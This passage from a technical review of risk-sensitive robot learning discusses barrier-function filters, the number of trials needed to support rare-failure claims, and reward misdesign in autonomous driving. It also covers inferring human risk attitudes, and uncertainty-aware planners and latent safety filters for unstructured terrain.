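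With σ = 0.5, the penalty is about −1.13 before any weighting. Its first part measures how far the policy's proposal violates the barrier condition, and the rest measures how much the filter changed the proposal. The penalty is zero if the proposal is 0.5 metres per second or less.

Yang and colleagues tested each part of the method in a simple simulated task where a point had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

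| Training | With filter at run time | Without filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the fully trained policy fails in 7.3% of layouts instead of 1.0%. A policy trained with the filter but without the penalty does worse than one trained with neither, presumably because it learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Most of the performance that remains without the filter comes from the penalty. Training with the penalty alone gives almost the same success rate as training with both, although the combination does better under random disturbances (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter did prevent violations during training, which matters more if the robot learns on hardware.

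The theorem in *CBF-RL* applies to a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity under a controller that already satisfies the barrier condition. It bounds how far h can drop when the simulator moves in small time steps instead of continuously, which justifies the filter used in training. The theorem does not cover the policy that runs on the humanoid, because that policy runs without the filter and nothing else forces it to satisfy the condition. Nobody has proved that it does. Instead of a hard constraint, the robot relies on what the policy learned from the penalty and the filter during training.

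The humanoid could not have used the filter on stairs anyway. For that task, h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The simulator provides this distance during training, but the physical robot has no terrain sensing for the task and relies on measurements of its joints and its own motion, so it cannot compute h.

The physical humanoid steered around obstacles that its camera had located, even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. It climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors, and steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier clipped the riser and stumbled. These demonstrations show that the behaviour can transfer from simulation to a real humanoid, but Yang and colleagues give no trial counts, so the failure rate can't be estimated. The barrier also covers only contact between foot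 and riser, so a robot could satisfy it and still lose its balance.

### How many runs a claim about rare failure needs

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a fall. If its true fall rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 25 such runs the true rate could still be about 11%, and it takes about 150 to support a rate under 2%. If the robot fails once, supporting that same 2% claim takes 236 runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates the reliability of trained policies, gives run counts for a weaker claim, a failure rate under 5% at 90% confidence. That takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

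The table applies the 95% bound to the hardware trials.

| Trial | Failures counted | Runs | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodnar and colleagues, three risk-averse policies together | 1 broken finger | 630 | 0.75% |
| Zeng and Dixit, any one policy on flat ground | 0 | 15 | 18% |
| Zeng and Dixit, α = 0.05 on grass | 3 (85% success, assuming 20 runs) | 20 | 34% |
| Schneider and colleagues, risk-averse, 41 cm step | 1 failed attempt | 7 | 52% |
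| Yang and colleagues, all hardware tests | Not reported | Not reported | No bound possible |

Only the grasping trial is large enough to support a claim about rare failures, and that claim concerns breakages, which the researchers counted as an afterthought. The walking trials are too small to show that a robot meets the 2% fall rate in the rubble example, let alone a 1% limit.

Comparing two policies takes even more runs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% with the usual error rates takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same calculation for fall rates of 1% and 2% gives about 2,300 runs per policy. Estimating a risk measure that depends on the tail takes still more data. The worst 5% of 15 runs is less than one run, so the hardware trials on the Go2 cannot check the CVaR at 0.05 that one of its policies trained on.

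According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), hardware evaluations of robot manipulation typically use 10 to 60 trials, often with no report of whether the comparison is statistically valid. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticises papers that give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an industrial team that now runs 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy is running. Even 50 trials without a failure would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

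Scoring progress on a continuous scale can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with continuous scores. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be to record how far it tilts on each run, as well as whether it falls. This helps only if large tilts lead to falls, and it provides no information about hazards without warning signs.

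All these figures assume independent runs, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a robot makes 150 crossings without falling, ten on each of 15 rubble piles, and that any given pile either always makes it fall or never does. The 150 runs then provide only 15 independent observations, and the robot could still fall every time on up to 18% of rubble piles.

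## Studies of how much risk people and published rewards accept

A trial can estimate how often a robot falls, but someone has to choose the penalty, limit or level α that determines whether that rate is acceptable. Researchers have examined the values designers choose and whether people's behaviour and stated preferences could supply better ones.

### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return G of three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. If the reward ranks success above parking and parking above a crash, there is a success probability p at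 which driving and parking have the same mean return:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

One of the rewards, by Isele and colleagues, is for a car turning left at an intersection along a path of about 20 metres. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for completing the turn. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds.

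| Trip | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The equation gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes in 16% of its attempts. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, it drives 5.56 × 0.02 km, or 0.11 km, per collision.

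Only one other reward puts the three trips in the right order, and it accepts a collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but its formula gives about −2,342, which fits the published result.) The other seven rank a crash halfway above staying parked, so they favour driving however likely a crash is. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where road safety is not a goal. Another, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives one point per metre, so a car that crashes after 500 metres gets about 501 points, while a parked car gets none.

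For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Their estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 is about 2,000 km, roughly 2,000 times the distance under the reward for which a collision every 1.02 km is acceptable. They assumed that alcohol multiplies crash risk by 37, so the figure for sober drivers of that age is about 75,000 km. Because American society lets sober teenagers drive and forbids drunk ones to, Knox and colleagues treat the two figures as very rough bounds on how often it accepts collisions. Police reports miss many minor bumps, and intersections are more dangerous than most stretches of road, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

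To match even the drunk teenager, the collision penalty at the intersection would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. Training with the risk measure CVaR at α = 0.1 would lower the accepted crash rate from 16.5% to 1.65%, or one collision every 1.2 km. Matching the teenager's 2,000 km per collision would take an α of about 0.00006. The accepted rate also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. If the limit were 210 seconds, the parked car's return under the same reward would be −10.5, and a guaranteed crash would have a higher return than waiting.

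For the rubble route, the corresponding figure is the fall rate of 4.2%, or about one fall in 24 crossings. A rescue team can probably judge that rate more easily than it can judge whether the penalty for a fall should be 200.

Designers have a reason to keep penalties low. Under a high penalty, a policy that still crashes often may correctly learn not to drive and then never improve, much like Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot under a high fixed penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. With either method, the designer still has to decide what that value is.

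### Rewards tuned until training works

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. The practice extends beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

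Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each expert chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from the one the expert intended. Sixty-eight percent of the experts overfitted their rewards, meaning that the rewards suited the chosen algorithm or settings at the expense of performance with others. In separate computer experiments with thousands of reward functions, a reward's rank under one set of learning conditions was largely uncorrelated with its rank under another.

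One cause of the mistakes was that experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up the ratings over a run. Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for each step that it stays upright on the rubble and 50 points for reaching the far side, which ends the run. The robot can then earn more by standing still on the rubble for 200 steps, which collects 200 points, than by crossing quickly.

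The study suggests that a published collision penalty may have been chosen only because it made one algorithm learn, and that other designers should not copy it as a judgement of how bad collisions are. The study does not measure anyone's tolerance of risk, because its grid world contains no catastrophe.

### Inferring risk attitudes from driving

A robot could infer how much risk to accept from what people do, instead of asking a designer. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward or cost that would explain a person's actions. Most versions assume that the person minimises mean cost. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues assume instead that the person uses some coherent risk measure, which the program has to find. Their paper extends a 2017 conference paper by Majumdar, Singh and others that used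 a simpler driving game.

Someone who uses a coherent risk measure judges each option by its mean cost under the worst distribution in some set. The program starts with every possible distribution and removes those that the person's choices rule out. Suppose it is given each outcome's cost to a person and records that person's choices between the rubble and the detour. If the person takes the detour at a cost of 18, the highest fall probability in the set must be at least 4.2%. If the person crosses the rubble when the detour costs 30, that probability can be at most 10.5%. The true rate is 2%, so if the person's measure is CVaR, α lies between 0.19 and 0.475.

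Singh and colleagues prove that, for single decisions with known, strictly convex costs, the remaining set eventually predicts the person's actions exactly, given unlimited examples of optimal choices. Their driving experiment involved sequences of decisions and imperfect drivers, so they used a statistical version without that guarantee. It assumes that drivers look two decisions ahead and usually choose the less risky option.

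Ten participants used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car kept going, accelerated or braked (probability 0.3 each) or changed lanes (probability 0.1). Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions. The comparison model had the same structure but minimised mean cost under the true probabilities.

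The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower and about 11% lower on average. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind and behaved as if the leader had a 50% to 85% chance of braking. The smallest improvement was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind and seemed to be risk-neutral. For the cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model did worse only where the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

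These results show that people differ, and that a minute of driving is enough to detect some of the difference. The cautious driver was not necessarily averse to risk, because participants had to guess how often the leader brakes, and a driver who overestimated that rate would behave the same way. A collision in the game also hurt nobody, so the inferred attitudes may not carry over to a real road.

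### Why caution and cost look alike

The program must usually infer both the person's costs and their risk measure, and behaviour depends on the combination. On the rubble, using CVaR at α = 0.1 leads to the same choices as adding a penalty of 1,710 per fall, as long as the fall rate is at most 10%. If Anna uses that CVaR and thinks a fall costs 200, and Ben is risk-neutral and thinks it costs 1,910, they will make the same choices on such piles, and an observer could not tell which of them uses CVaR.

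But Anna never assigns the rubble a penalty above 200, so she would cross a pile where the robot falls half the time to avoid a detour with a penalty of 300, while Ben would take the detour. If the robot had watched Ben on safer piles and concluded that he had Anna's preferences, it would now take a risk that he would refuse. Telling their preferences apart in advance requires either their choices about very dangerous piles or independent evidence of the penalty each person assigns to a fall.

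Singh and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their mathematics. A person's choice depends on products of a cost weight c(h) and a distorted probability v(j), so their program first estimates each product

z(j, h) = v(j) c(h)

as a single unknown. Both sets of numbers add up to one by convention, so summing z over j gives c(h) and summing over h gives v(j). This recovers both exactly only if the estimated table of products really has that form, which the program cannot guarantee. If different estimates of the weights cluster tightly, they can have more confidence in the result.

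The researchers argue that changing the cost weights alone cannot explain what drivers do. For the most cautious driver, the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models had nearly the same weights, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted the driver much better. But both models used the same six cost terms, which the researchers had picked by hand. A risk-neutral model with a steeper cost for getting too close might have predicted that driver just as well.

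### Human distortions of probability

Coherent measures describe a consistent person, but people are often inconsistent. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is a leading description of how they actually choose. It has two parts. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and they distort probabilities. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, give Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the distortion:

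w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

With η = 0.7, for instance, a 2% chance counts as 6.0% and a 90% chance as 78%, so rare events gain weight and likely ones lose it. If the robot on the rubble weighted the fall rate this way but left the costs unchanged, it would value the route at 21.5 and take the detour.

Markowitz and colleagues see two benefits in imitating people. Attention to rare events may prevent catastrophes in unfamiliar settings, and a reference point lets a robot treat gains and losses differently. They acknowledge that human judgement has known flaws and that imitation may be only a step towards something better.

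Both parts of the theory can also lead a robot to make bad choices. At a fall rate of 90%, the rubble's mean cost is 181, but the distorted value is about 159, so the robot would choose the rubble over a detour with a cost of 170. Because the distortion understates the danger when a fall is very likely, it falls outside the measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend, which never lower the probability of a high cost.

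Changing the reference point can change the choice even when the outcomes stay the same. Suppose the detour costs 20, a gain or loss of size x counts as x^0.88, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. A team that measures every cost from zero prefers the rubble, because its weighted loss is 30.4, compared with 31.4 for the detour. A team that treats the detour as normal compares a possible gain worth 7.0 with a possible loss worth 13.1, so it chooses the detour.

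Markowitz and colleagues simulated a robot that had to reach a goal among pedestrians who could not see it. The robot earned reward for progress and received a small penalty for each step. A collision carried no separate penalty, but it ended the run, so the robot could earn no more reward for progress. They first trained a network to maximise the mean reward. They then retrained only its last layer, separately for each of three objectives, by making random changes to the weights in opposite directions and comparing the results. The training used 10 pedestrians, and each test consisted of 5,000 runs.

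| Objective | Goal reached, 10 pedestrians | Mean reward, 10 | 1% quantile of reward, 10 | Goal reached, 11–15 | 1% quantile of reward, 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 29.4% | 0.418 | −0.172 | 18.8% | −0.066 |
| Prospect theory | 34.3% | 0.432 | −0.085 | 24.0% | −0.123 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 2.8% | 0.262 | −0.029 | 1.8% | −0.020 |

The robot trained with prospect theory moved more slowly and reached the goal more often. It also had a higher mean reward than the robot trained to maximise the mean, which would be impossible if the second robot had learned the best policy, so some of the advantage may come from more successful optimisation. In denser crowds, the robot trained with prospect theory had a worse 1% quantile than the other robot. Markowitz and colleagues think that the distortion of probabilities played at most a small role, and they tested no human participants.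 The experiment is therefore weak evidence for copying that distortion.

The CVaR result suggests a problem with the reward. The CVaR robot had the best 1% quantile but almost never reached the goal. Its runs were the shortest on average, so most must have ended in collisions. The worst returns probably came from long runs with little progress, which an early collision cuts short.

Using the theory to predict people's behavior is different from using it to make decisions for them. To predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, a robot needs a model of how pedestrians judge risk, including their errors. But when the robot chooses its own route, there is no reason for it to copy an error that the people at risk would correct if someone pointed it out.

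### Learning from comparisons

People can also say which of two runs they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns a reward from many such comparisons. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) combines this method with static CVaR and allows for an adversary who reverses some of the answers.

After each run, a person compares it with a fixed reference run. The probability that the person prefers the new run rises with the difference in total reward. To limit the damage from reversed answers, the program gives less weight to comparisons that involve features of the reward about which it still knows little. Ni and Lai measure regret, the total amount by which the CVaR of the chosen policies falls short of the best possible. When the transition probabilities are known, it grows at most in proportion to

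(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here K is the number of runs, d the number of reward features and C the largest number of reversed answers. κ is a lower bound on how steeply the probability of preferring a run rises with the difference in reward. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 but the second by 10, because CVaR can give a bad run up to 1/α times its normal weight. A more cautious objective is therefore more vulnerable to false answers.

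The bound also shows why comparisons reveal little about how bad a disaster is. With the detour as the reference run, a normal crossing is better by 8 and a fall is worse by 182. If people prefer the normal crossing to the detour 69% of the time, the usual logistic model predicts that they would prefer the fall to the detour about once in 80 million comparisons. The curve is almost flat there, so κ is tiny and the bound is very large. In practice everyone prefers the detour to a fall, and their answers do not show whether the fall is 50 or 500 units worse.

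The method also does not learn how cautious people are, because the designer sets α. Comparisons of finished runs could not reveal this anyway, since a cautious person and a reckless one can both prefer a normal crossing to the detour and the detour to a fall. They differ in how high a chance of a fall they accept, so the questions have to mention chances. If a rescue team says it would switch to the detour once the fall rate exceeds 1%, a designer can reproduce that answer with a penalty of 810 for a fall, or with a penalty of 200 and α = 0.24.

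### Whose tolerance counts

All of these methods measure the risk attitude of the person driving or answering questions. A participant who follows another car at three car lengths accepts a risk of collision on behalf of the people in both cars. A robot that learned its following distance from that driver would impose the same risk on others who never agreed to it.

Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with an interest in how a car drives. How much weight each group deserves may differ between vehicles and regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward reflects these interests. They discuss the possibility of expressing every effect in money and adding up everyone's gains and losses. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which US agencies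 use to put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

Suppose one unit of cost in the rubble example is $100, and a person stands below the route. If one fall in a thousand kills that person, each crossing carries a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, which adds $232 to the cost at the official value. The rubble's mean cost rises from 13.8 to 16.1, still below the detour's 18, so the robot crosses, and the team saves money by exposing the bystander to that risk.

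Adding up losses and savings cannot show whether that is fair. The owner seems the right person to choose α when the owner bears the loss, as when a robot damages only itself. Bystanders gain nothing from a shorter route, so there is good reason to let them or a regulator set a separate limit that savings cannot offset. If the limit were a one-in-a-million risk of death per crossing for anyone below, the robot would have to take the detour whenever a person was there.

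## Why unstructured settings make risk harder to specify

A limit on the risk to bystanders, such as one death per million crossings of rubble, is useful only if someone knows how often the robot falls in the building it is about to enter. In an unstructured environment, that fall rate usually comes from other buildings. Even a correct rate may apply to only one way of reaching the rubble, and it covers only the hazards that someone has managed to describe.

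### Probabilities from other terrain

Suppose unfamiliar rubble makes the robot fall in 5% of runs instead of 2%. The mean cost of crossing is then 19.5, so even a risk-neutral robot should take the detour. A robot that relies on the 2% figure still crosses, although nothing is wrong with its reward or its risk measure. The uncertainty about the fall rate is epistemic, since more data about this kind of rubble would correct the figure.

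Two systems for off-road robots show how a risk measure can account for such ignorance. Both plan a path with a model of the terrain instead of learning a policy by reinforcement, and they apply CVaR to the model's predictions.

Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe software that guided wheeled and four-legged robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots explored unknown tunnels, caves and underground rooms. The robot builds a grid map from laser scans and gives each cell a cost that combines hazards such as obstacles, steps, slopes, holes and slippery ground. Because the scans are noisy and incomplete, this cost has a standard deviation σ as well as a mean μ. If the cost is normally distributed,

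CVaR_α = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ and Φ belong to the standard normal distribution, as before. (STEP's own α runs the other way, so that its 0.95 is 0.05 here.)

Suppose two cells both have a mean cost of 0.3. The robot has scanned one from close by, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and has only glimpsed the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. At α = 0.9 their risk-adjusted costs are 0.31 and 0.36, so the robot hardly distinguishes them. At α = 0.1 they are 0.39 and 0.83, and STEP's maps mark anything above 0.5 as risky. A cautious robot therefore avoids ground it has not seen well. A closer view shrinks the standard deviation, and the cell may then become acceptable.

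In 50 simulated runs on random maps, a nearly risk-neutral setting typically produced shorter paths, while a cautious one led to long detours. The robot's position was always known in simulation, which is not the case underground. In the field, Dixit and colleagues used STEP in a lava tube, a mine, an abandoned subway and the competition's final course, which included a mock-up of a warehouse after an earthquake and a small cave with loose rock. They report that the robot planned safe paths through the difficult sections they describe, but they don't say how many attempts or failures there were. The field work shows that a real robot can plan with CVaR fast enough to be useful, but not how many accidents this prevents.

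STEP also assumes that the surroundings stay still, so it cannot account for falling debris or rubble that moves underfoot. A loose slab that the robot has scanned well has a small standard deviation, so it may look safe.

The other system, *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023), checks whether the robot has experience of similar ground. It trains a network to predict traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Bushes that look the same may let the robot through or stop it, so the network predicts a probability for each level of traction. The planner then simulates possible paths using the average of the lowest fraction α of traction values.

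A separate part of the network measures how closely the terrain resembles the training data. The planner penalises paths over terrain that falls below a similarity threshold. Similarity also determines how much the system trusts its own prediction:

p = (n₀p₀ + np̂) / (n₀ + n)

Here p̂ is the network's prediction, and n is the amount of evidence, which grows with similarity. The starting assumption p₀, which has weight n₀, is that all outcomes are equally likely. The table applies this formula to falls on the rubble, with a prediction of 2%, a starting assumption of 50% and n₀ = 2.

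| Evidence n | Fall rate used | Mean cost of the rubble | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2% | 14.2 | Rubble |
| 50 | 3.8% | 17.3 | Rubble |
| 5 | 15.7% | 39.9 | Detour |
| 0 | 50% | 105 | Detour |

With these settings, the robot needs evidence equivalent to about 42 crossings before it will use the rubble. That number depends on the starting assumption, which someone has to choose.

Cai and colleagues tested the similarity threshold by training on data from one forest and simulating a robot in another, with ten runs on each of two difficult routes. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate by up to 30%, and with a strict threshold nearly all runs succeeded, though they took longer. They then trained a model on five minutes of walking by Spot, a four-legged robot, and sent the robot into much taller vegetation. In six trials with the threshold, it needed no human help. Without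 the threshold, it got stuck and people had to steer it out. Six trials without an intervention are consistent with a true intervention rate of up to 39%. Cai and colleagues also chose test areas without short, rigid obstacles.

Making the planner more cautious about traction by lowering α eventually reduced its success rate in simulation, because it assumed so little traction that its simulated paths became too short to find a way round obstacles. In the physical tests, the best values of α were only mildly cautious, at 0.8 for a small car and 0.9 for Spot. The threshold also cannot help the robot choose between the rubble and the detour if it has never seen ground like either, because both routes get the penalty.

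### Risk that depends on the way there

To rate a whole path, STEP uses a nested CVaR, which in this case adds up the cells' CVaR values. For 100 cells with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, this adds about 18 to the mean cost at α = 0.1. That figure is correct if all the errors come from one wrong estimate of the robot's position. If the errors in different cells are independent, they largely cancel, and the CVaR of the total adds only about 1.8. In either case, the sum gives a cell the same risk however the robot reaches it.

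Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, reject that assumption. They define risk as the probability that the robot does not finish its path, because it crashes or gets stuck. Suppose the path has steps 0 to n and there are r kinds of hazard. If r_k is the probability that hazard k stops the robot at step i, given every step before it, then

risk = 1 − Π_i Π_k (1 − r_k(s₀, …, s_i))

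where Π stands for a product over all steps and all hazards. Their example is a robot that arrives at a muddy spot. If it came through mud, its wheels have lost their grip and it will probably get stuck, but if it came by a clean path, the risk at the same spot may be minimal.

Hazards can be sorted by how much of the robot's history affects the risk. The table uses examples from the dissertation *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020).

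| Kind of hazard | What it depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locale-dependent | The current position | Distance to the nearest obstacle, visibility, unstable ground |
| Action-dependent | The last two positions as well | Length of a move, sharpness of a turn |
| Traverse-dependent | The whole path so far | Tether length, points where the tether touches something, wheel slip, remaining battery |

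When risks are small, the product formula gives nearly the same result as adding them. For twenty slabs with a 0.1% risk each, the sum is 2% and the formula gives 1.98%. With a 10% risk at each slab, the sum is an impossible 200% and the formula gives 88%. An earlier version of the framework, in *Explicit Motion Risk Representation* by Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, assumed that the risks of separate steps could be added. *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance* (2020) calls that assumption questionable.

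The dependence on history can matter even when each risk is small. Suppose the rubble has ten slabs, and the robot's risk of falling at each is 0.2% with clean feet and 2% with muddy feet. The robot can reach the rubble through a muddy corridor at a cost of 1 or a dry one at a cost of 3. A standard path planner keeps only the lowest-cost way to reach each place, so it discards the dry corridor. This raises the risk of a fall on the rubble from 2% to 18.3% and the mean cost of the whole trip from 16.8 to 45.8.

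An engineer can fix the problem in this example by including mud on the feet in the robot's state. In an unstructured environment, though, the engineer has to know which parts of the past matter, and the robot needs a sensor for each of them.

The case that motivated Xiao and colleagues was a search for victims of a disaster at the Crandall Canyon Mine in Utah in 2007. Rescuers lowered a small robot into the mine through a narrow borehole four times, and all four runs failed:

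- The lowering system failed.
- The robot met a blockage in the borehole.
- Water, debris and drilling foam built up on the lens, and the team had to remove the robot to clean it.
- The tether caught on the mesh roof of the mine. After the team had freed the robot, the tether broke in the eroding borehole and the robot was lost.

A risk function based on distance to obstacles might have covered the blockage, but not the other three causes. Xiao and colleagues' definition covers all four. However, like Geibel and Wysotzki's error probability, it ignores severity, so a dirty lens counts the same as a lost robot.

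The framework also assumes that, given the path so far, different hazards occur independently at any one step. This is doubtful in the mine, where falling debris can jam a robot and cover its lens at the same moment. The formula also needs a probability for every hazard at every step, and four failed runs are far too few to estimate them. *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2019) builds a path planner on the definition and reports physical experiments in confined spaces. The planner's paths are safest only according to the probabilities that someone has entered.

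### Hazards without a formula

A control barrier function needs a formula for the safe set, such as the distance to an edge. Nobody has a practical formula for when a bag is about to spill, because that depends on the position of every sweet inside it and on how the plastic folds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the formula with labelled camera images.

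Their method separates failures from the states that lead to them. A function ℓ(s) is negative when the robot has already failed. The safety value V(s) looks ahead:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does. In the earlier braking example, a robot that is 0.5 metres from an edge but needs 1 metre to stop has not failed yet, so ℓ is 0.5. Its value V is −0.5, because even full braking takes it half a metre over the edge.

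For a bag of sweets, both ℓ and f are unknown, so Nakamura and colleagues learn them in three stages:

1. A world model learns to compress camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers, and to predict how each action changes it.
2. A classifier learns ℓ from images that a person has labelled as safe or failed.
3. Reinforcement learning computes V and a safety policy from the world model's predictions, without further trials on the robot.

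At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

The clearest test of the method used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem whose exact answer is known. Using images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting positions where this was possible. A filter with access to the true state kept it safe from 246.

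In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table shows results over 50 runs for the arm's original policy, trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, and for two filters. SQRL, the alternative filter, comes from work on constrained Markov decision processes and blocks actions whose estimated risk of a violation exceeds a limit.

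| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 36% and 20% about one time in ten. The arm knocked blocks over about equally often with the latent filter and with the stricter version of SQRL, but it seldom finished its task with SQRL.

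A physical robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful lifts and 150 showed spills. To get a policy prone to spilling, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on a bag with a hidden seal inside, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. In runs where it grasped the bag, this policy spilled sweets 11 times out of 15 without the filter and 4 times out of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A difference this large between the spill rates would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

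Labeling images makes it easy to state a constraint, but what the constraint means then depends on the person labeling. Nakamura and colleagues count one Skittle spilled on the table as a violation, the same as spilling most of the bag. Someone who did not mind a single Skittle would label the images differently and get a different unsafe set. Binary labels also don't record severity, although the filter happened to reduce both the number and the size of spills.

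The method needs examples of failure because the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. Spilling 150 bags of sweets to get such examples is practical, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone. Examples of that hazard would have to come from simulation, accident records or staged scenes with dummies.

### When the world model is wrong

Gaps in the training data can make a safety filter too restrictive or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's model on data without right turns, the filter treated positions as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports the opposite error, with training data that never showed the robot entering the failure region. When the robot approached that region, the world model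 predicted that the robot would jump to a safe place, so the filter could not prevent the failure.

In the tests with the physical arm, a small difference between objects could determine whether the filter worked. The filter, trained only on red Skittles bags, also prevented spills from green and purple ones, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar while the world model predicted their movement wrongly.

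Later filters estimate how far to trust the world model. UNISafe, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes it, compares the predictions of an ensemble and treats latent states as unsafe when the predictions disagree too much. *When World Models Lie* proposes measuring the error directly. After each step, its filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses these errors to construct a set of states the robot might be in, then takes the lowest safety value in the set, so large errors make the robot more cautious.

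The size of the set comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that widens a range after it misses the true value and narrows it after it contains the true value. The paper proves a bound on how often the range fails to cover the prediction error over a finite run. The bound doesn't apply to the safety value that the filter computes for each state, which could still be wrong. The filter also becomes more cautious only after a large prediction error, and with a stiff bag, the first such error might come when the sweets are already falling.

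### Open lists of hazards

Whether something is a hazard often depends on what is around it. A towel is harmless on a chair but can start a fire on a hot stove. A designer could write a rule for this pair, but a home with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 pairs, and some dangers involve three objects or a person's age or health. Researchers call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, because it depends on what things are as well as where they are.

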